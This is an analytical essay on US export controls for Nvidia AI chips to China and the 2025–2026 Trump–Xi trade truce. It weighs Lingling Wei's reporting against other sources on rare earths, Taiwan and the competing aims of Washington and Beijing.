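In December Trump compromised by allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to customers vetted by the Commerce Department, but not Blackwell or its successor, Rubin. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 and has larger, faster memory, so it can train large models as well as run them. It is less powerful than the reduced Blackwell that Trump had considered, but far more powerful than the H20. Nvidia said the decision "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America", according to DW.

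According to a person familiar with the deliberations cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), Trump concluded that the risk was lower because Huawei already sold AI systems with comparable performance. The options had ranged from exporting no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market to overwhelm Huawei. Bloomberg judged the H200 at least a generation ahead of China's best technology, but Huawei can still match an Nvidia system by linking a larger number of slower chips. The security risk also depends a good deal on how many such systems China can build, and Washington can't learn much about that from the performance of one system.

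The government's share rose to 25%. Trump called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and in practice it became one. Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia pays 25% to import them into the United States before shipping them to China. The detour makes little commercial sense, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import charge is probably easier to defend in court than a share of the sales.

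Economy asked Wei in January 2026 how she understood the White House's reversals on the H20 and the H200. Wei pointed to "huge lobbying efforts" by Nvidia and said the technology industry seemed to have considerable sway over Trump. She had no sense that he was interested in the technical details that make the controls matter for national security, so, she said, one could argue that he was easily persuaded when billionaire friends pressed him. She added that Congress and parts of the administration still disagreed, and that selling the H200 had not been "smooth sailing".

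Wei was offering analysis here, and her own reporting complicates it. Huang lobbied just as hard for Blackwell and lost once Rubio and the others opposed him. The reason Bloomberg's source gave for the H200 decision was also close to Huang's argument about Huawei. Huang seems to have done best when officials could repeat his argument as policy and few of them were prepared to oppose it.

### What reached China

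The H200 decision produced no sales for months. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but TechRepublic reported in *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) that none had received any. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered about two million H200s in January, but Lutnick said in May that China's central government was holding back purchases to protect its own industry.

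Small deliveries began in the summer. Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, each received about 10,000 chips, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Beijing had told companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland, but they could send it to Hong Kong and let engineers use it over the network.

In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those sales were about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue that quarter. A 25% tariff on the chips would come to $600 million if customs valued them at their sale price.

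AsiaOne also carried a Reuters estimate that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would come to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

### Dependence or security

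Developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips use the company's programming tools, and moving that work to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Supporters of the sales argue that as long as Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei gets less revenue and less practice, and American technology remains the world's standard. Bessent said he did not want Huawei to have "a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's program of building infrastructure abroad. Huang has pointed out that about half of the world's AI researchers work in China. In December 2026 he told Congress that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market, and compared the danger to America's loss of leadership in 5G mobile networks, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

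Opponents reply that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and that every chip sold gives them more. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the United States "should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". Others worry mainly that China's armed forces will use the chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December 2026 that she had met no American who wanted to "let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us". The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, was just as firm (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). An H200 used to answer questions from ByteDance's customers could also be used for military work, and Washington has few ways to check how a chip is used once it reaches China.

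Both camps include companies with money at stake. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use the chips. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told The Wire China that Nvidia wants Chinese customers partly because its largest American customers are designing their own chips.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an Nvidia chip sold to China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to the supply. A sale takes business from Huawei, Nvidia's main competitor, if the buyer would otherwise have bought Huawei chips, but it gives China more computing power if Huawei already sells everything it can make. Chinese companies were short of computing power in late 2026, which suggests that most sales would have added to China's supply, at least in the short run.

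Beijing kept out chips that Chinese companies wanted, even though this set back their AI work, apparently because it thought imports would hurt domestic chipmakers. That is some evidence that Lutnick and Huang were right that sales would slow Huawei down. But the strategy only works if China is willing to buy the chips, and Lutnick had described it on television before the first H20 could ship.

Smuggling weakens the case for relying on vetted customers. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang conceded to congressional investigators in December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said the company had not known. If Nvidia could lose track of chips it sold outside China, it would probably struggle to track chips sold inside the country. Supporters of licensed sales could still reasonably argue that legal trade at least shows Washington who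 the first buyer is.

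## What the reporting said each side wanted

Wei had been reporting since the summer of 2025 that Xi wanted time to make China less dependent on American technology. Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy Nvidia's chips fits that aim. She reported that Xi also wanted Washington to treat China as an equal and to declare that it opposed Taiwan's independence. Trump's aims, as she described them, were more immediate. He wanted farm sales, rare earths and a series of summits with Xi.

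### He Lifeng's instructions

In her June profile of He Lifeng, Wei explained his mandate by contrasting it with the first trade war. China's lead negotiator then was Liu He, a Harvard-trained pragmatist who favored markets and understood American concerns. Two years of talks ended in a deal that most observers thought favored the United States. Wei wrote that Xi's chief objective was for this trade war to go differently. According to investingLive's *China trade negotiator He Lifeng won't be easy to deal with* (2025), the profile placed the earlier deal in the tradition of China's "century of humiliation", when foreign powers dictated terms to a weak Chinese state. The profile also left open the possibility of another agreement in which China would promise to buy American goods, though Beijing would want something in return.

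People who consult with Chinese officials told Wei that Xi considered China better prepared and more self-sufficient than in 2018 and 2019. The vice premier's conduct is stronger evidence, because the Americans across the table could see it. In Geneva, he won a tariff pause like the ones Trump had given other countries but refused China. Wei reported his promise on rare earths, and the slow licensing that followed, as fact.

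Beijing objected to the Huawei warning, which Washington said only restated an existing policy, and to Washington's plan to revoke Chinese students' visas. So the slow licences could reflect a mandate to be tough, or ordinary retaliation by a government that thought the other side had cheated first.

In the Hoover Institution interview of January 2026, Wei called the rare-earth controls of April 2025 an inflection point. She said they showed that China's leaders, who had been tentative in Trump's first term, now saw themselves as equals of the United States and were not afraid to use their strongest trade weapon. She was speaking as an analyst and cited no source for what the leaders thought. She also thought Beijing still regarded the United States as a formidable competitor, and said Chinese leaders had noticed the American capture of Venezuela's president.

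### Time to catch up

Wei's *習近平數十年來為與美國的冷戰做準備* (2025) covers Xi's longer-term aims. It is a Chinese translation of her July 4 article on his decades of preparation for a cold war with the United States. She wrote that Beijing wanted to revive the regular "dialogues" that Washington considered a waste of time, and that for Xi they were a way to stall. Minxin Pei, a professor at Claremont McKenna College, told her that Chinese officials fully intended to take a hard line and drag things out. Robert Hormats, who advised Henry Kissinger on economics in the 1970s, thought Xi's goal was technological leadership.

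Wei was not sure the strategy would work. Party control was stifling private companies, and the drive to make everything at home was deepening deflation. She wrote that Xi might tolerate both if the long contest wore the United States out.

In her October 28 article, Wei combined unnamed sources, named experts and her own conclusions. The table separates them.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Xi is close to a "strategic stalemate", in which American pressure becomes manageable and China gains time to catch up | People who consult with Chinese officials |
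| Trump is reversing his own first-term approach to China | Evan Medeiros, a former Obama administration official |
| Each side will use the truce to prepare for the next trade fight | Daniel Bahar, a former US trade official |
| Washington is re-engaging because open confrontation has become too costly | "Some analysts", unnamed |
| Beijing's concessions are tactical, and Xi will not bend on his core interests | Wei |
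| Time is what Xi needs most | Wei |

Bahar's examples were China's push for self-sufficiency in chips and the American race to find other supplies of rare earths. Wei concluded that Xi wanted time for China's technology industries. She based this on anonymous sources and on a public event, a Communist Party meeting the week before, at which the leadership committed to five more years of heavy state investment in manufacturing and technology.

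After the May 2026 summit, a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security publicly used the same phrase, describing the rivalry as entering "a new phase of strategic stalemate", according to Inside Story. This suggests that Wei's sources knew how people in Beijing's policy circles talked. It is weaker evidence of Xi's own views, since the think tank's analysts, like Wei's sources, may not speak for him.

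### One word on Taiwan

The Journal's September 27 article also reported a political aim. In the extract that Goddard republished, people familiar with the matter said Xi planned to press Trump to state formally that the United States "opposes" Taiwan's independence, whereas American policy was that it "does not support" independence. Senators who later cited the article credited it to Wei alone, so she very probably wrote it.

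The article explained how opposing Taiwanese independence differs from not supporting it, in a passage that Newser's *Xi Pushing for Big Policy Shift From Trump* (2025) reproduced. A government that doesn't support independence can claim to be neutral, but one that opposes it has taken Beijing's side against Taiwanese sovereignty. The change in wording could also strengthen Xi at home. Medeiros told the Journal that driving a wedge between Washington and Taipei was Beijing's "holy grail", according to the radio station WJBC. An opinion writer in the Taipei Times (2026) worried that Trump would agree to the new wording as part of a deal and convince himself that nothing important had changed.

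Other accounts described the request less dramatically. Bloomberg described Xi as renewing an old push. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told its reporters that Beijing was mainly testing Washington's resolve on the wording. Magzter's longer extract from the same report, *China Pushes US to Oppose Taiwan Independence in Major Shift*, cites a second unnamed person, who said the request was one of many from the Chinese side and that the administration had not decided on it. The Journal's sources called the request Xi's "ultimate prize". Both descriptions can be right, because Xi could want one item on a long list far more than the others.

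Twelve Democratic senators cited Wei's article in a letter to Trump on October 29, the day before he met Xi in Busan (Office of Senator Cortez Masto, 2025). They referred to its report that Xi was seeking the statement, and told Trump that American support for Taiwan should not be on the agenda. They pointed to other signs that he might give away too much. Cabinet members had called the July decision on AI chips a "negotiating chip" for rare earths, and the administration had reportedly told Taiwan's president to cancel a stopover in the United States. The senators also objected to reported Chinese requests for looser security limits on investment.

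The letter is not independent evidence for the article, because the senators had relied on it. But it shows that the report had political effects within about a month. Twelve senators used the Journal's account of what Xi planned to request to tell the president what he must refuse. That account came from unnamed sources.

*At Trump-Xi Summit, a Chance to Set the Terms on Taiwan* (Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher, 2026) says the two leaders were happy to ignore Taiwan at Busan. This is only weak evidence against the article, which had described a year of meetings. By May 2026, the same three writers listed a public American statement against Taiwanese independence among Xi's priorities. *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (FPRI, 2026) reports that Trump kept the existing wording that month, but *Trump thinks Taiwan is a very good negotiating chip with China* (Fortune, 2026) found that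 he repeated some of Xi's account of the island's government.

In September Xi told Trump that China wanted the United States to uphold the "correct position" of opposing Taiwan independence, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump-Xi summit live* (2026). So within a year the request was public and the Journal's sources had proved accurate, but Xi had still not got what he asked for.

### What Trump wanted

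Wei's October 28 article is also her main account of the American side. She anticipated the main terms of the Busan truce and thought Washington might also refrain from further measures against China. She wrote that soybean sales would please Republican-voting states and that the summits would let Trump present himself as the dealmaker who had brought Beijing back to negotiations.

Wei contrasted Trump's approach with that of presidents from Bill Clinton to Barack Obama, who had pursued engagement in the hope that trade would make China more open politically. Trump did not share that hope and wanted particular goods and scheduled meetings, with a trip to Beijing early in 2026 and a return visit by Xi later that year.

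Wei's headline said that Trump was rebuilding the relationship "his way", which fits poorly with some of her own evidence. If China's control of rare earths had made confrontation too damaging, as the analysts she cited believed, then Trump hadn't set the terms alone. The visits also gave Xi something he valued, since his last state visit to Washington had been in 2015.

In Wei's account, Trump was willing to discuss chip sales that most of his advisers opposed, so the American side had no single aim on technology. Her account of its trade aims matches what others expected. Before the May summit, Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) listed soybeans, natural gas and Boeing aircraft among Trump's aims. It described such purchases as unlikely to make up for what the 2025 trade war had cost American businesses.

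### The "tactical pause"

When Economy asked Wei in January how she would define the relationship, Wei called it a "tactical pause". She said both governments had accepted strategic decoupling, in which each would reduce its dependence on the other in sectors that matter for security while other trade continued. Neither wanted to escalate again before it was ready. Wei compared the truce to a managed divorce, then agreed with Economy that it was more like a separation.

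Wei had firmer evidence for China than for the United States. Beijing was spending heavily on semiconductors, energy and agriculture, and a senior Chinese policy adviser had told her a few weeks earlier that the country was putting its economy on a "war footing". She took this to mean that China was preparing for a possible conflict, especially over Taiwan, not planning to start one. The United States had talked for years about finding other suppliers of critical minerals, and she thought it had recently begun trying harder.

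Wei called the scope for a real deal under such a pause "quite narrow" and listed Boeing planes, energy, farm goods and perhaps the reopening of consulates as possible areas. Nobody was still talking about market access or reform of China's economic model, both central to earlier American demands. She expected Xi to use the year's meetings to seek statements from Trump that would shake confidence in Taipei. Economy thought a framework for Chinese investment in the United States might be possible if both sides were more ambitious, and Wei said she would look into it.

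### Stalling, stalemate or the upper hand

Other writers agreed that Beijing was buying time but disagreed about what else it wanted. In *The Art of the Stall*, published in the New York Times after the London talks, Pierson (2025) argued that China used rare earths to apply pressure and then drew Washington into long discussions of procedure. A "framework" for more talks meant nobody had to settle American complaints about subsidies and dumping. Jonathan Czin, a former CIA analyst, told Pierson that China was "very comfortable" with skirmishes followed by diplomacy that only restored the previous situation.

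This is close to Wei's July article. But Wei reported in January that Chinese officials were anxious because Washington had not started planning the next summit, and Xi had little reason to care about its timing if he only wanted to stall. His repeated requests on Taiwan also suggest that he wanted something from the meetings themselves. Pierson put more weight on the risks. China's economy was weaker than in the first trade war, and Trump could lose patience and raise tariffs again. Wei's sources had described China as better prepared. The two accounts may not conflict, because an economy can depend less on the United States and still grow more slowly.

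CSIS's *A Confident Beijing Welcomes President Trump* (2026) goes further than Wei. In it, Scott Kennedy writes that after 18 months of talking to officials, businesspeople and scholars in Beijing, he was convinced that China's leaders expected to outmaneuver Trump. He attributed their confidence to China's technological progress, its success in deflecting American pressure since April 2025, and a series of visits to Beijing by Western leaders seeking to repair relations. Nearly every official he had met in the previous six months knew the acronym TACO, for "Trump always chickens out".

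A leader who wants a stalemate should protect the truce, while one who expects to win should keep asking for more. Kennedy's view may differ from Wei's partly because he wrote later, after the US Supreme Court had strengthened China's position in February 2026 by ruling against the tariffs that Trump imposed under emergency powers. Kennedy could also question officials in person, whereas Wei can't report from Beijing. But officials speaking to an American visitor shortly before a summit had good reason to sound confident, and Kennedy himself pointed to rising unemployment, weak demand and a purge of the army. Shihoko Goto, writing for FPRI (2026) after the summit, thought neither side had a clear upper hand.

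Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, disagreed with Wei more directly. Wang wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026) that both governments were losing interest in decoupling.

### The truce in 2026

The May summit in Beijing produced roughly the narrow deal that Wei had expected. The Asia Group's *Trump and Xi left the hardest questions for next time* (2026) described movement on beef and soybeans and a modest Boeing order. The governments also agreed to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Investment was closer to Economy's suggestion than to Wei's list. Wang's view gets some support from Cory Combs of Trivium China, who told DigiChina that this board could become an important route for Chinese technology into the United States.

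Chip controls were "notably absent" from the talks, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), partly because Beijing felt less urgency as it moved towards self-sufficiency. This fits Wei's account of why Xi wanted time, though Chatham House had expected him to press for access to American technology. The Asia Group said Trump avoided the subject too, because it was dangerous within his own party.

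Beijing may not have had a single aim on chips either. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told DigiChina that Chinese security hawks distrusted Nvidia's products, while AI companies wanted the computing power. She said the number of H200s Beijing let in would show which camp was winning.

China kept up its pressure over minerals on June 22 by barring exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American companies. They included MP Materials, the largest rare-earth producer in the United States, and USA Rare Earth, which is developing a magnet plant in South Carolina. According to S&P Global's *China's tougher rare earths rules put pressure on supply* (2026), the order also made traders responsible if Chinese material reached one of the ten companies through them. Five days earlier, the Group of Seven had set targets for limiting rare-earth imports from any single country outside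 the bloc.

Bahar had said that the United States would use the truce to build its own supply chains. China was now obstructing the companies building them, which is hard to reconcile with a declining interest in decoupling. The obstruction also goes beyond the patient stalling that Pierson described.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides extended the truce by only two months, from November 10 to January 10, 2027. Bessent said China was meeting its soybean commitment but lagging on $17 billion of other farm purchases (ChinaTechNews, *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026). American officials also complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling short. The leaders agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

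New Commerce Department rules put the truce under more strain on November 16. They required American approval before overseas data centers could supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, which had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. Chinese companies could still rent capacity inside the United States. The rules also required licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

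*China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) says the truce rested on an unwritten bargain in which Washington held off on new technology curbs and China kept supplying minerals. Wei's October 2025 article had mentioned American restraint as a possible part of the deal. By November 2026, each government could accuse the other of breaking its side of the bargain.

The rules threatened China's effort to catch up technologically, which, according to Wei, was why Xi needed the truce. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented overseas data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Beijing threatened countermeasures but did not impose any that month. On November 24 it extended its pause on a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, although it could have retaliated just by letting the pause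 expire three days later.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, because American agencies had "different practices". Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that officials in Beijing blamed the new rules on divisions within the administration and saw this as a reason to stay close to the president. Both remarks fit Wei's picture of a Washington divided over technology, with Trump more open to Chinese requests than many of his officials.

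Beijing's restraint also fits Wei's account of Xi buying time, but he had other reasons for it. He faces a party congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials. Trump had also just pressed Nvidia to reinstate Huang, the best-known American advocate of chip sales to China, as chief executive. The extended pause now ends on January 10 with the rest of the truce. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move on chips went further.
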